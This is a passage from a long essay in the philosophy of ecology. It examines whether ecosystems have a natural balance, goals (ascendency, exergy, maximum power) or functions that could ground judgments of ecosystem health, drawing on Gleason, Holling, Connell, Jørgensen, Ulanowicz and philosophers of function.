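In *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926), Henry Gleason, a botanist at the New York Botanical Garden, accepted most of Clements's observations but rejected his view that a plant community is an organism. Gleason argued that two processes produce all vegetation: seeds arrive, partly by accident, and the environment determines which survive.

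He asked readers to imagine identical ponds dug in farmland, far from any marsh. Wind carries cattail seeds to some of them, and birds bring bulrushes or irises to others. Within three or four years every pond looks different, though the environment was the same in each. As the ponds silt up, one may become a willow thicket and another a buttonbush thicket. A third that happens to receive no shrub seeds may become a small meadow, and none of the three has departed from what it should have been.

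Gleason also had evidence from the forests along the Mississippi floodplain, where each mile looks just like the next. But species gradually appear and disappear downstream, and after several hundred miles the flora is almost completely different. There is no logical place for an ecologist to draw a boundary between one community and another, though organisms generally have boundaries.

Regrowth, which can look like the land healing itself, also depends on seed from nearby forest. When loggers cut a beech and maple forest in northern Michigan and fires burned over the clearing, fireweed, raspberry and elder took over. Within a few years, saplings of the original trees grew taller than them. Gleason pointed out that the shrubs might last much longer if loggers had also cut all the forest near enough to supply seed.

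*H.A. Gleason and the Individualistic Hypothesis Revisited* (2002) corrects two common misreadings of Gleason. He didn't think that communities are random collections of species, or that plants respond only to the physical environment. Chance alone may determine which plants first colonise a new sand dune, but as the cover thickens, the plants change the light and soil for one another, and the environment becomes more selective. Similar vegetation recurs within a region because the same flora supplies the seeds and similar conditions select which ones grow.

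Gleason even kept the word "climax", using it for a stage at which effective changes have ceased, though they may start again at any time. But he dropped the idea of a standard example. Of several examples of one type of vegetation, he wrote, "there is no more reason for regarding one as typical than another". Few ecologists took up his view until the late 1940s and 1950s.

### What long records showed

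Fossil pollen in lake mud let ecologists check whether communities behave as units. If a forest is an organism, its species should have moved north together as the ice sheets melted. Margaret Davis and other pollen researchers found that the trees of eastern North America had spread at different speeds and along different routes.

The ecologist Daniel Botkin gave one such history, quoted in Partridge (2005), for the Boundary Waters region of Minnesota and Ontario. After the ice retreated, the land was tundra and then spruce forest. About 9,200 years ago, jack pine and red pine replaced the spruce. Paper birch and alder arrived about 8,300 years ago and white pine about 7,000 years ago, after which spruce returned, probably because the climate had cooled. Each forest lasted roughly a thousand years, with little or no human influence. Botkin asked which of them was the natural state.

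Ernest Partridge, an environmental philosopher, replies that the natural state is whatever the climate and other conditions of the time bring about. This keeps the idea of a natural state by allowing that state to change over time. But Botkin attributes the changes partly to climate and partly to the slow return of species that the ice had driven south. If white pine was missing 8,000 years ago partly because it had not yet arrived, climate alone did not determine the forest. And if "other conditions" include which seeds have arrived, every forest is in its natural state, and the term no longer distinguishes one forest from another.

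In *On the Evidence Needed to Judge Ecological Stability or Persistence* (1983), Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa asked what would count as evidence of balance. To demonstrate a stable equilibrium, an ecologist has to see the system return to it after a disturbance; constant numbers are not enough. The observations must also continue at least until every individual present at the start has died, because an unchanging stand of trees may only show that trees live a long time. The area must be large enough for young to replace the adults that die.

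Connell and Sousa applied these standards to published long-term censuses. The populations ranged from fairly constant to highly variable, with no clear line between those that might be in equilibrium and those that were not. Only a few might have been in stable cycles. Connell and Sousa concluded that it was more realistic to ask whether a population persists within certain limits than whether it has an equilibrium in the physicist's sense.

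Records that meet such standards take a long time to collect, and Connell spent much of his career collecting them. *The legacy of Connell's long-term time-series data* (Schroeter, Connell and Swarbrick, 2010) describes studies of rainforest, coral reef, rocky shore and desert shrubs that spanned six decades. *A Long-Term Study of Competition and Diversity of Corals* (Connell, Hughes and colleagues, 2004) uses a record from Heron Island on the Great Barrier Reef that runs from 1962 to 2000, which is still shorter than the lifetime of many rainforest trees.

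Other researchers found that disturbance could maintain features that ecologists had credited to equilibrium. Sousa (1979) lists two older explanations for why many species can live together. Each species may be the best competitor for its own share of the food or space, or each may defeat some rivals and lose to others, so that none takes over. Both explanations assume that the community is near equilibrium. *Diversity in Tropical Rain Forests and Coral Reefs* (Connell, 1978) argued instead that storms and other disturbances keep these forests and reefs diverse by preventing them from reaching an equilibrium with fewer species.

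Sousa tested the idea on seashore boulders, where waves overturn small boulders more often than large ones. Small boulders carried a few early colonists, and a single red alga dominated the large ones. Medium-sized boulders had the most species. When he fixed small boulders in place, they went through the same succession as large ones, so the difference came from how often the waves turned them over. Under a natural state model, the waves would count as interference, but a manager who stopped them would eventually have fewer species.

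### More than one place to settle

Holling distinguished stability from resilience, two properties that had been conflated in the word "balance." He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change while keeping the same relationships between its populations.

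The spruce budworm, a caterpillar of eastern Canadian forests, shows why the difference matters. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s, and between them the insect was very rare. In those periods, balsam fir crowds spruce and birch. When a run of dry years coincides with mature fir, budworm numbers rise sharply and the caterpillars kill much of the fir, which gives spruce and birch room to grow. Holling argued that without outbreaks, fir would exclude them. This great instability in numbers allows the mixture of species to persist.

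A population can also lose resilience while its numbers stay steady. Fishing crews on Lake Michigan caught about six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940, so an observer in 1940 would have had four decades of data in favour of a balance. Catches then rose for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasite that had reached the lake through a canal. Holling thought heavy fishing had already left the trout unable to withstand even a small extra loss.

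He pictured such a system as a ball in a bowl with a slice cut out of the rim. The ball returns after small pushes, but a large enough push sends it through the gap. He used the term "domain of attraction" for the region from which the system returns. A system with several domains can leave one and settle in another. In 1939, for example, experimenters began trapping perch in Windermere, an English lake, and perch numbers fell drastically within three years. Nobody had removed any from the lake's north basin since 1947, but the population had shown no tendency to recover.

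If a system has several equilibria, there is no single "state to which the system returns" that could serve as a norm. It was less certain how often natural systems have more than one. Connell and Sousa found no good evidence of multiple stable states in populations that people were not exploiting, and said that earlier claims often compared places with very different physical conditions. A similar objection applies to the Great Lakes, because lampreys and other foreign species had arrived, and a low number of trout might be the only equilibrium of a changed lake. Holling could reply that lake herring declined in the early 1920s, before the worst pollution. He also admitted that his examples were a biased sample and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered fully. Ecologists have since found stronger cases, notably shallow lakes that can be either clear or murky at the same nutrient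 level.

### Why area and time span change the answer

Whether a system looks balanced depends on how much of it an observer watches and for how long. In the invented landscape, a forest patch has a 90% chance of staying forest each year. Someone who watches one patch for five years has a 59% chance of seeing no change, and might then call the patch stable. Over twenty years, that chance falls to 12%.

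Watching more patches makes the landscape look steadier. If patches change independently, the share of forest among 100 of them typically differs from its long-run value of 77% by about 4 percentage points. Among 10,000 patches it typically differs by 0.4 points, so the share would look almost constant to an observer, even though 18% of the patches change cover every year. Real fires spread from patch to patch, so a real landscape would have to be larger than its largest fires to look this steady. Over thousands of years even the largest landscape would drift, as the Boundary Waters did, because the climate and the available species change.

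Area can affect what happens as well as what an observer sees. Holling describes an experiment by Huffaker and colleagues with predatory mites and the plant-eating mites they hunt. When the mites could move freely around a small enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When barriers slowed their movement, both species persisted, because survivors in one part could recolonise another.

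Justus (2021), in *The Balance of Nature*, argues that ecologists can still define stability precisely, using three measures: how little a disturbance moves a system, how fast the system returns, and how large a disturbance it can return from. But an ecologist can't measure any of these without first choosing which state counts as undisturbed. She may have good reasons for her choice, but it doesn't imply that the system ought to be in that state, just as measuring hills from sea level doesn't imply that land ought to be at sea level.

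### Did ecologists really believe it?

Partridge argues that critics of the balance of nature attacked a position that few ecologists held. Botkin had described a traditional view in which undisturbed nature is constant, returns to its original state after a disturbance, and is better in that state than in any other. Partridge looked through about half a dozen standard textbooks on his shelves and found nobody defending this view. Clements himself wrote that even the most stable community "is never in complete equilibrium". Charles Elton, a founder of animal ecology, wrote that the balance of nature "does not exist and perhaps never has existed". *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms* (Tansley, 1935) reports that plant ecologists by then generally admitted that vegetation is constantly changing.

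The textbooks are weak evidence, as Partridge partly concedes. Those he names date from 1993 to 1997, after *The New York Times* had reported in 1990 that many scientists were abandoning the idea. His Odum quotation dates from 1992, more than twenty years after Odum's famous paper. The statements by Clements and Elton are better evidence and do show that leading ecologists never thought nature stood still.

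However, the natural state model doesn't require nature to be constant. Aristotle knew that many stones are held up off the ground, but still thought their natural place was below. Clements could likewise accept that disturbed ground is everywhere and still regard it as returning to the climax. Partridge's quotations therefore count against the claim that ecologists believed in constancy, but they don't show that ecologists had no natural state in mind.

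Partridge also defends a weaker kind of balance, which he compares to walking. A walker keeps falling forward and catching herself, so her posture is never in equilibrium even though her walking is steady. Similarly, he argues, an ecosystem may never return to its earlier composition but may still recover its "health" and "integrity". He admits that nobody has settled how to grade ecosystem health. Until someone does, an observer can't tell a recovered ecosystem from one that has merely changed. The comparison also assumes that ecosystems have goals, which is the point in dispute. A walker is going somewhere, and Partridge himself calls the walk "goal-oriented".

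### Is resilience the old balance under a new name?

Delettre and Korniliou (2022) argue that resilience is a more sophisticated version of the balance of nature. This is plausible for one common use of the word. Many ecologists and engineers measure resilience by how quickly a system returns to its previous equilibrium, which Holling called stability. They still treat one state as the reference and every other state as a departure from it.

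As an account of how ecosystems behave, Holling's own concept of resilience does not seem to be a version of the natural state model, because it differs from that model on all three main points. A resilient system can have several equilibria, so none of them is the natural one. It can reach them by different routes, depending on its history, so it has no normal course of development. Disturbances such as budworm outbreaks are part of how the system works rather than interference.

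Resilience is harder to separate from an observer's objectives once people start to treat it as a good thing. A lake choked with algae can be highly resilient, and so can a dictatorship. Carpenter and colleagues (2001) ask what is supposed to be resilient, and to what. In the budworm forest, Holling chose to look at the relationships between the insect, its enemies and the trees. An observer who cared only about balsam fir would have described each outbreak as a collapse. If a manager tries to preserve the relationships Holling chose, that goal comes from his choice and not from the forest.

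### Two objections that are easy to confuse

One objection to the balance of nature is that equilibrium is rare. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on the place, the size of the area and the number of years observed. The other objection is that an equilibrium would not be a goal even where one exists, and field data on how often ecosystems return to equilibrium could not refute that.

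Two of Partridge's examples of equilibrium, a furnace with a thermostat and a desert lake with no outlet, clarify the second objection. Both systems correct themselves, but only the furnace has a target, which is a temperature that somebody chose. When streams bring more water to the lake, it spreads, and its larger surface loses more to evaporation until losses match the inflow. In a drier period it shrinks until they match again. Nobody chose the lake's level, and no part of the lake compares its present level with a desired one.

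The invented landscape is another example. If a fire turned every patch to grass and the probabilities stayed the same, forest would cover 62% of the landscape after five years and 76% after ten. This is a clear return to equilibrium of the kind Clements described, but it follows entirely from nine fixed probabilities, none of which depends on how much forest there is or ought to be.

In *Restoring the Balance* (2021), John Vucetich defends the idea of balance, by which he means that predators limit the number of plant-eaters and so protect the vegetation. Robinson's *The Balance of Nature?* (2022) contrasts this defence with John Kricher's 2009 book, which calls the balance of nature a myth. Defenders of Vucetich's view cite the Kaibab Plateau in Arizona, where people killed off predators in the early twentieth century to increase the deer. The deer damaged their habitat and then starved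 in large numbers. Ecologists have long disputed the details of that case, but the mechanism does operate in some places. Vucetich's defence is strongest when read as a claim about this mechanism, which doesn't require a fixed state to which nature returns.

Robinson, a philosopher and conservationist, thinks that Kricher attacks a straw man and that a balance of nature need not involve any purpose. But his own example of balance is a tightrope walker who constantly adjusts her position. Like Partridge's walker, she has an aim, and a change in deer numbers after the wolves have gone is not evidence of an aim.

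Vucetich's ethics rests only partly on the balance of nature. According to Robinson, he also argues that squirrels, wolverines and many other animals have interests, and that people should generally not interfere when animals pursue those interests. This is at least a stated reason for keeping predators on a plateau, though someone may reject the premise. Starving deer plausibly have an interest in food, whether or not the plateau has ever been in equilibrium.

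## What goals have ecologists computed for ecosystems?

Some ecologists have estimated how energy and matter move through lakes, marshes and forests, and proposed quantities that an ecosystem maximises or minimises as it develops. Systems ecologists call such a quantity a goal function, or an orientor, and the earliest proposal dates from the 1920s. Some of these quantities tend to rise during succession, but nobody has shown that ecosystems maximise any of them. Ecologists began to use them as standards for judging ecosystems only when they took mature ecosystems as the model of healthy ones.

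### A pond as a set of flows

To compute most goal functions, an ecologist divides the ecosystem into compartments, such as algae or fish, and estimates how much energy or matter passes between them in a given time. Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009) write the flow from compartment i to compartment j as Tᵢⱼ in *Quantifying sustainability*. The full record also includes flows into and out of the ecosystem.

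Two hypothetical ponds receive the same sunlight. In one, water fleas eat algae and fish eat water fleas. The other has no fish, so it has more water fleas, and they eat more of the algae. The energy in anything that no animal eats leaves the pond as heat. Both ponds are in a steady state, meaning every compartment loses as much energy each day as it receives.

| Energy per day | Pond with fish | Pond without fish |
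| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight to algae | 100 | 100 |
| Algae to water fleas | 40 | 60 |
| Water fleas to fish | 10 | – |
| Heat from algae | 60 | 40 |
| Heat from water fleas | 30 | 60 |
| Heat from fish | 10 | – |

### Four candidate goals

The oldest proposed goal is maximum power. Howard Odum, Eugene Odum's brother, developed it from papers that Alfred Lotka published in the 1920s. In a flow network, power is roughly the total flow, T = ΣTᵢⱼ. The columns add up to 250 for the pond with fish and 260 for the pond without.

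Robert Ulanowicz proposed that ecosystems increase their ascendency, which combines the size of the flows with how orderly they are:

A = Σ Tᵢⱼ log₂(Tᵢⱼ T / (Outᵢ Inⱼ))

Outᵢ is everything that leaves compartment i, and Inⱼ is everything that enters j. The logarithm is zero when the flow from i to j is the size you would expect from those two totals, and it grows as energy from i goes more reliably to j. For example, the 40 units that pass from algae to water fleas contribute 40 × log₂(40 × 250 / (100 × 40)) ≈ 53. Ascendency is 287 with fish and 306 without. Ulanowicz expected ascendency to rise because species that benefit one another form loops, and the more efficient loops draw resources away from the rest.

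Sven Erik Jørgensen and Henning Mejer proposed maximum exergy storage. Exergy is the work a system could do while coming into equilibrium with its surroundings. Jørgensen (2000), in *Application of exergy and specific exergy as ecological indicators of coastal areas*, takes the surroundings to be a lifeless "inorganic soup" and calculates an index:

Ex = Σ βᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the amount of each kind of organism and βᵢ is a weight that reflects the chemical energy in the organism's tissue and the improbability of its genes arising by chance, so it rises with the number of genes. Dead organic matter has a weight of 1, algae 3.9, zooplankton 30 to 46, fish 300 to 370 and people 740. Suppose each square metre of the pond with fish holds 10 grams of algae, 4 of water fleas and 2 of fish, while the other pond holds 5 grams of algae and 8 of water fleas. With weights of 3.9, 40 and 330, the index is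 39 + 160 + 660 = 859 with fish and 340 without.

The remaining proposal is that ecosystems maximise dissipation, or entropy production, which is closely related. The entropy a pond produces depends mainly on the heat it releases divided by its absolute temperature. Both ponds are in a steady state, so they release as much energy as they capture, which is 100 units a day. A pond in a steady state can dissipate more only by capturing more sunlight.

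| Quantity | Pond with fish | Pond without fish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power (total flow) | 250 | 260 |
| Ascendency | 287 | 306 |
| Exergy index | 859 | 340 |
| Heat released | 100 | 100 |

Removing the fish would bring the ponds closer to their supposed goal by two of these measures, take them further from it by another, and make no difference by the last. The numbers are invented, and others would have made the measures agree. The exergy result also depends on the weights, since fish make up an eighth of the first pond's biomass but 77% of its exergy. If a gram of fish had the same weight as a gram of water fleas, the first pond's index would be 279, lower than that of the pond without fish.

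### Ten principles in one network

*Complementarity of ecological goal functions* (Fath, Patten and Choi, 2001) expresses ten such principles in a single framework for steady-state networks and concludes that they are "all mutually consistent". Besides the four above, the ten include maximum cycling, maximum residence time (how long energy stays in the system) and minimum specific dissipation (the energy lost for each unit stored). An ecosystem can satisfy both maximum dissipation and minimum specific dissipation if its stores grow faster than its losses.

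Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic. In a steady state, the energy stored equals the daily input multiplied by the average number of days that energy stays (the residence time). Specific dissipation is therefore 1 divided by the residence time, so minimising it is the same as maximising residence time.

An example in Fath, in *Quo vadis ecosystem*, follows a network of four compartments through three kinds of growth:

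| Network | Input, and total loss | Throughflow | Storage | Loss per unit stored | Residence time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 5 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| With more input | 10 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| With an extra link | 10 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| With more efficient transfers | 10 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 0.21 | 4.7 |

These columns all follow from two numbers, the input and the throughflow, which is the total that passes through the compartments. Fath has each compartment hold one time-step's worth of what passes through it, so storage always equals throughflow. Dividing loss by storage gives the next column, and dividing storage by input gives the last. The same relationships would hold for water running through connected tanks. In the invented ponds, fish hold energy for longer than algae do and have a much higher weight, so storage and total flow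 can move in opposite directions.

Jørgensen himself found a looser agreement in *Toward a Consistent Pattern of Ecosystem Theories* (2001), which distinguishes growth in biomass, in the network's links and in information. Throughflow, ascendency and stored exergy rise with all three, but dissipation, entropy production and residence time change with only one or two of them.

Most of these quantities summarise the same flows and stores, so the fact that they rise together is weaker evidence of a real tendency than it would be if they were unrelated. Their agreement is more like that of the many reward functions that fit the invented landscape equally well. The network analysis does show that if an ecosystem comes to hold energy for longer, it will usually score higher on several measures at once. Only field records can show whether ecosystems do hold energy for longer. Goal functions have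 an advantage over the landscape's rewards here, because a field record could show a goal function falling.

### What the field evidence supports

Nielsen, Müller and colleagues (2020) review the field in *Thermodynamics in Ecology* and conclude that exergy increases during succession. Estimates for land, which Fath takes from James Kay and Eric Schneider, are consistent with this. A clear-cut area used 49% of the incoming exergy and stored 0.59 megajoules per square metre, while a natural forest used 71% and stored 26. A tropical rainforest used about the same share as the natural forest but stored 64. This suggests that dissipation levels off while storage continues to rise, although the figures come from different places rather than from one place as it develops.

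A rise in exergy is also much easier to explain than a maximum. The untouched half of Broadbalk must have gained a great deal of exergy as trees replaced wheat, because trees are large. In what he calls a tentative ecosystem theory, Jørgensen (2006) makes the stronger claim that when an ecosystem could develop in more than one way, it will tend to take the way that stores the most exergy under the prevailing conditions. To test this, an ecologist needs to know what else the ecosystem could have done. An analyst has to invent the same list of options before applying IRL to a forest.

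The evidence also comes mostly from aquatic ecosystems, and Nielsen and colleagues think the field's major problem is that ecologists can only calculate thermodynamic properties, not measure them. Jørgensen (2007), in *Application of exergy as thermodynamic indicator in ecology*, accepts that nobody can find the exergy of an entire ecosystem and describes his figure as a relative index. Entropy production is no easier to calculate. Kleidon (2018), refereeing a study of longleaf pine in *Interactive comment on "Quantifying energy use efficiency via maximum entropy production"*, found major deficiencies in how the study calculated its entropy figures.

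The exergy weights depend on gene counts that biologists have since revised. Jørgensen's table from 2000 lists 250,000 genes for people and at least 100,000 for fish. Genome sequencing later showed that most animals, including people, have protein-coding genes numbering in the low tens of thousands. At 20,000 genes, his formula would give people a weight of about 58 instead of 740, not far above his figure for zooplankton. Later tables use other weights, but it is hard to treat a goal function as a physical property of a lake when its values change this much with a revised gene count.

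Rutger de Wit objected to using the word "exergy" at all. *Do all ecosystems maximise their distance with respect to thermodynamic equilibrium* (De Wit, 2005) argues that evolution used energy to build up genetic information, but that nobody can get this energy back as work. If so, most of the index does not measure exergy, which means the capacity to do work. De Wit still thought that some of Jørgensen's core ideas were worth testing. Jørgensen replied in *Answer to Rutger de Wit's comments*.

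*Ecosystem maturity* (Christensen, 1995) finds evidence against Ulanowicz's prediction that as an ecosystem matures, its ascendency makes up a growing share of the highest value its flows would allow. The paper ranks 41 models of aquatic ecosystems by several of Eugene Odum's criteria for maturity, and finds a strong negative correlation between maturity and this share. It also finds that exergy, as calculated there, mostly reflects total biomass.

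Maximum power and maximum entropy production also lack widely agreed theoretical derivations, according to *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology* (Chapman, Childers and Vallino, 2015), which still credits both principles with great potential. In standard food-web models with more than one feeding level, the stable state is not always the one that produces the most entropy. Without a derivation, an ecologist who finds an exception can't tell whether the principle is false or does not apply to that ecosystem.

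### Is the goal meant literally?

Proponents disagree about whether ecosystems really have goals. Jørgensen (2002), in *Goal Functions, Ecological Indicators and Orientators*, says that goal functions describe the direction in which ecosystems develop and do not imply "predetermined goals". *Network Orientors*, a chapter on ascendency, instead uses "propensity", the philosopher Karl Popper's word for a tendency that falls short of certainty. Other systems ecologists accept some degree of real goal orientation because they think the behaviour of such complex systems makes no sense without it. This argument is weak, because the weather is also very complex and meteorologists explain it without goals.

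Justin Donhauser (2016) argues in *Theoretical ecology as etiological from the start* that ecologists are using a metaphor when they say that ecosystems organise themselves. He is answering critics who take this language at face value, such as the philosopher Mark Sagoff, who sees "magical thinking" in the idea. Chemists use a similar metaphor when they explain why salt dissolves by saying that sodium and chlorine attract each other, and nobody thinks the atoms have desires. In Donhauser's example from ecology, G. Evelyn Hutchinson imagined in 1948 that populations regulate themselves, and this helped him work out which interactions between organisms and nutrients could keep their numbers within limits.

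Donhauser also gives a mechanism for one kind of goal function. When nutrients change, the plant species best suited to the new conditions outcompete the others, so the community may keep producing about as much biomass as conditions allow. Competition between plants explains this result, and no goal of the community is involved. This is a good answer to Sagoff, and it fits Jørgensen's own denial.

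Donhauser's reading is less successful as a defence of exergy maximisation as a general law. On this reading, "ecosystems function to maximize exergy" states what a network will do if it qualifies as an ecosystem. A network that stopped maximising exergy would then no longer be an ecosystem, so no observation of an ecosystem could count against the claim. Donhauser accepts in a footnote that ecologists should expect to find some networks that do not maximise energy.

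### How a trend became a measure of health

A goal attributed to ecosystems can become a standard for judging their health, even if the goal is only a metaphor. In the 1960s George Woodwell irradiated part of an oak and pine forest and found that the vegetation changed in the reverse order of succession as the dose increased. In *Quantifying the trends expected in developing ecosystems*, Mageau, Costanza and Ulanowicz (1998) build on this result and on similar lists of symptoms from Eugene Odum. They reason that if succession brings more diversity and tighter recycling of nutrients, then a loss of either indicates stress, and an index that tracks succession can measure an ecosystem's health.

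Radiation harmed Woodwell's trees. But he found that the changes resembled those on exposed mountain slopes and in places with salt spray, where the vegetation may be doing as well as it ever has. So the reversed pattern can occur in harsh conditions even when nothing is wrong. An ecologist who calls the mountain slope unhealthy has to assume that it should resemble the sheltered forest below.

Mageau and colleagues tested their indices on a simulated ecosystem in which fast-growing generalists give way to efficient specialists. They had chosen the species' growth rates and feeding habits to produce this sequence. The share of generalists accounted for 97% of the variation in ascendency and 96% of the variation in total flow. This shows that the indices can track succession in a model built to produce it, but the simulation contained no independent measure of health.

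In a 2000 study, Jørgensen takes a similar step with real data. He compares 11 attributes of 12 coastal ecosystems and finds that exergy predicts respiration much better than biomass does. He then treats exergy as a reasonably good measure of "absence of disease", resilience and vigour, although nobody had separately diagnosed any of the 12 as healthy or sick. He also notes that a lake overloaded with nutrients has very high exergy because it contains so many algae, so he adds a second indicator, exergy per gram of biomass, which is low in such a lake. The correction is sensible, but it shows that he already considered the lake unhealthy and adjusted the measure to agree.

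Ulanowicz came to doubt that more ascendency is always better. He and his colleagues describe three routes by which carbon passes from prawns to alligators in a Florida swamp, through turtles, fish or snakes. If only the most efficient route survived, the one through fish, ascendency would rise from 53.9 to 100.3, but the unused flexibility of the other routes, which they call reserve, would fall from 121.3 to zero. A virus that killed the fish would then cut the alligators off from the prawns.

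Ulanowicz and colleagues therefore look for the best balance between ascendency and reserve, measured as the ratio of ascendency to the sum of the two. Real ecosystems fall within a certain range of this ratio, which they call the "window of vitality", but do not cluster in any part of it. They place the optimum at the centre, where the ratio is about 0.46, because they assume that systems furthest from the edges are safest. They acknowledge that they chose one of the edges arbitrarily and that the true optimum may be lower, perhaps near 0.37.

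The uncertainty about the optimal ratio is large enough to reverse a diagnosis. Cone Spring, a small ecosystem that researchers often use as an example, has a ratio of 0.418. It has room to develop further if the optimum is 0.46, but is already too tightly organised if the optimum is 0.37.

How an observer defines the compartments matters just as much. The invented pond with fish has a ratio of 0.53, which would make it overdeveloped. If the observer records the water fleas as two species that eat the same food in equal amounts and lose energy in the same way, ascendency stays at 287 but reserve rises by 80. The ratio falls to 0.46, which puts the pond at the optimum even though nothing in it has changed.

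## Does having a function mean there is something an ecosystem ought to do?

A heart that stops pumping has failed, and this seems to be a fact about the heart, not about what anyone wants from it. If the plants and animals of a marsh had functions in the same sense, the marsh could fail too. An ecologist could then find out what it ought to be like without first deciding which marshes she considers healthy. Philosophers have proposed four main accounts of function for ecosystems. The one that applies most easily to large ecosystems does not allow for failure. The others apply clearly only to small, closely connected groups of species, or require someone to decide first which ecosystem should last. Even if an ecosystem could fail in this sense, that alone would not give anyone a reason to prevent the failure.

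### What a heart is supposed to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound at every beat, so a record of what hearts do would not show which effect matters. But a heart that pumps weakly is defective, while one that pumped well in silence would only be unusual.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the selected-effect account, in which the explanation is natural selection. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood, since the sound that comes with the pumping does not help explain why hearts exist.

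This account allows for malfunction because it defines a part's function by past selection. Selection favoured the hearts of an animal's ancestors because they pumped blood, so pumping is still the function of the animal's own heart when that heart can't pump. The account also distinguishes malfunction from poor performance in the wrong environment. In his essay *Can Ecosystems Malfunction?*, the ecologist John Drake retells Neander's example of penguins, which are short-sighted on land. Their eyes evolved to focus under water, where penguins feed, so they aren't malfunctioning when a penguin sees the beach as a blur. Someone who had watched penguins only on land could easily have concluded that their eyes were defective.

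Robert Cummins offered a very different account in 1975. *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions* (Morrow, 2022) restates it as the view that a part has a function when something it can do helps to explain something the whole system can do. Philosophers call this a causal-role function. The investigator picks which of the system's abilities to explain, so the heart's function is to pump if that ability is the body's delivery of oxygen, and to make a sound if it is the body's ability to reveal a faulty valve to a doctor with a stethoscope. Cummins's definition gives a part only the functions it can perform, so a heart that can't pump has lost that function rather than malfunctioned.

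Even on the selected-effect account, saying that something is "supposed to" happen does not imply that it is good when it happens. Natural selection equipped the malaria parasite to feed on haemoglobin in human blood cells, and doctors prescribe chloroquine because it disrupts this process. An argument for conserving ecosystems because they have functions therefore has to show both that ecosystems can malfunction and that it matters morally when they do.

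### A tree in a wetland

In *Invasive Species and Natural Function in Ecology*, Lean (2021) discusses whether function can justify controlling invasive species. He gives the example of the melaleuca, an Australian tree that has invaded the Florida Everglades. By his account, it dries out the ground by using a lot of water, and it promotes fires that it can survive and other plants can't. Many people would say that the tree makes the wetland malfunction.

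On the selected-effect account, the tree itself is working well, since the traits that get it through a fire are doing what selection in Australia favoured them for. For the wetland to malfunction, selection must have favoured its parts for what they do for the wetland. That could only happen if wetlands, or groups of species in them, had reproduced as units. Lean accepts that a few small groups may have done so. His best example is a Madagascan orchid with nectar at the end of a tube about a foot long, and the moth whose tongue is long enough to reach it. Each species needs the other, so the pair may compete and reproduce as a unit. A newcomer that separated them would cause a malfunction only in the pair.

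Millstein (2019), in *Functions and Functioning in Aldo Leopold's Land Ethic and in Ecology*, drops the requirement that selection act on the whole community. She builds on the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who thought people should treat the land as a community they belong to. She argues that a population has a function, such as parasite or predator, because it coevolved with particular other species. Morrow quotes one of her examples, in which two blister beetle populations each parasitise a different bee they have coevolved with. Millstein holds that populations performing such functions maintain, under certain conditions, what Leopold considered the healthy functioning of the land.

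This gives a standard without treating a marsh as an organism. If melaleucas crowded out the only host of some specialised insect, the insect could no longer do what it had coevolved to do. That is a fact about the insect and its host, and Lean doesn't see how to connect such facts to the larger community, especially when species live outside their historic ranges. In *Two Notions of Ecological Function*, Dussault (2022) objects that Millstein defends functions as activities, while the philosophers she is answering asked about the roles organisms play in ecosystems.

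### Functions relative to a question

Ecologists who ask about roles usually want to know how an ecosystem works, and Cummins's account suits this purpose. *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology* (Odenbaugh 2019) defends a version of it called the systemic capacity account. Robert Paine's classic 1960s experiment shows its appeal. Paine removed a predatory starfish, *Pisaster*, from a rocky shore. The mussels it had been eating multiplied and took over the space, and most of the other species disappeared. If an ecologist wants to explain how the shore supports so many species, she can say that one of the starfish's functions is to eat mussels, without claiming that selection ever acted on the shore as a whole. The account also covers nonliving things, such as lightning, which carries out roughly 5 to 8% of nitrogen fixation.

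An ecologist explaining why the Everglades burns can say that the melaleuca tree has the function of spreading fire, while one explaining how the marsh stays wet can say that the tree interferes with this. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither identifies a malfunction. In Lean's view, the tree has ended some of the wetland's causal relations, and people happen to dislike the result.

Critics consider the causal-role account too liberal because it gives functions to almost anything. Feral goats in Australia overgraze native plants, drive rock wallabies out of their shelters and spread weed seeds in their dung. On this account, they have a function in the collapse of one ecosystem and the growth of another. Antoine Dussault and Frédéric Bouchard have argued that calling this a function mischaracterizes a destructive relationship. Lean replies that it is a mistake to expect an explanation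 of what goats do to include a judgment of whether they should do it.

Morrow tries to make the account stricter without adding a value judgment. She notes that ecologists call browsing, but not overbrowsing, a function of deer, and eating urchins, but not eliminating them, a function of sea otters. Her explanation is that deer browse in any forest they live in but overbrowse only when there are too many of them. She therefore counts an activity as a function if a species can perform it in every likely state of the ecosystem and it helps explain how the ecosystem behaves in some of those states. A harmful activity can still be a function. Promoting fire is a function of eucalyptus trees even where severe fires do damage, and presumably of the melaleuca too.

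Morrow also argues against saying that a species malfunctions. Deer in an overbrowsed forest behave as they do everywhere, but there are too many of them, perhaps because there are too few predators. A plant that adds nitrogen to the soil may be welcome elsewhere but destructive in Hawai'i, where the native forests developed in soil with little nitrogen. If the same activity is desirable in one ecosystem and undesirable in another, it is hard to attribute the harm to a fault in the plant.

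In *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, Clark (2025) argues that philosophers should stop judging theories by how well they separate functions from everything else. Clark imagines an island with three interacting species, which a fourth species from a neighbouring island sometimes visits. It is unclear under all four theories whether the visitor has a function there. It may spread seeds after a storm but hardly matter once the residents have recovered. Clark thinks that demanding a sharp line assumes ecosystems have sharp edges, which they lack, and that a description of functions is good enough if it helps an ecologist understand what is happening.

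This proposal is sensible when the goal is explanation. One ecologist can include the visitor and another can leave it out, as long as each says what she is trying to explain. But the proposal would not help someone looking for malfunctions. To say that the melaleuca has damaged the wetland's functioning, and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, she needs a distinction between functions and other effects that doesn't depend on the purpose of the study.

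### Ecosystems that keep themselves going

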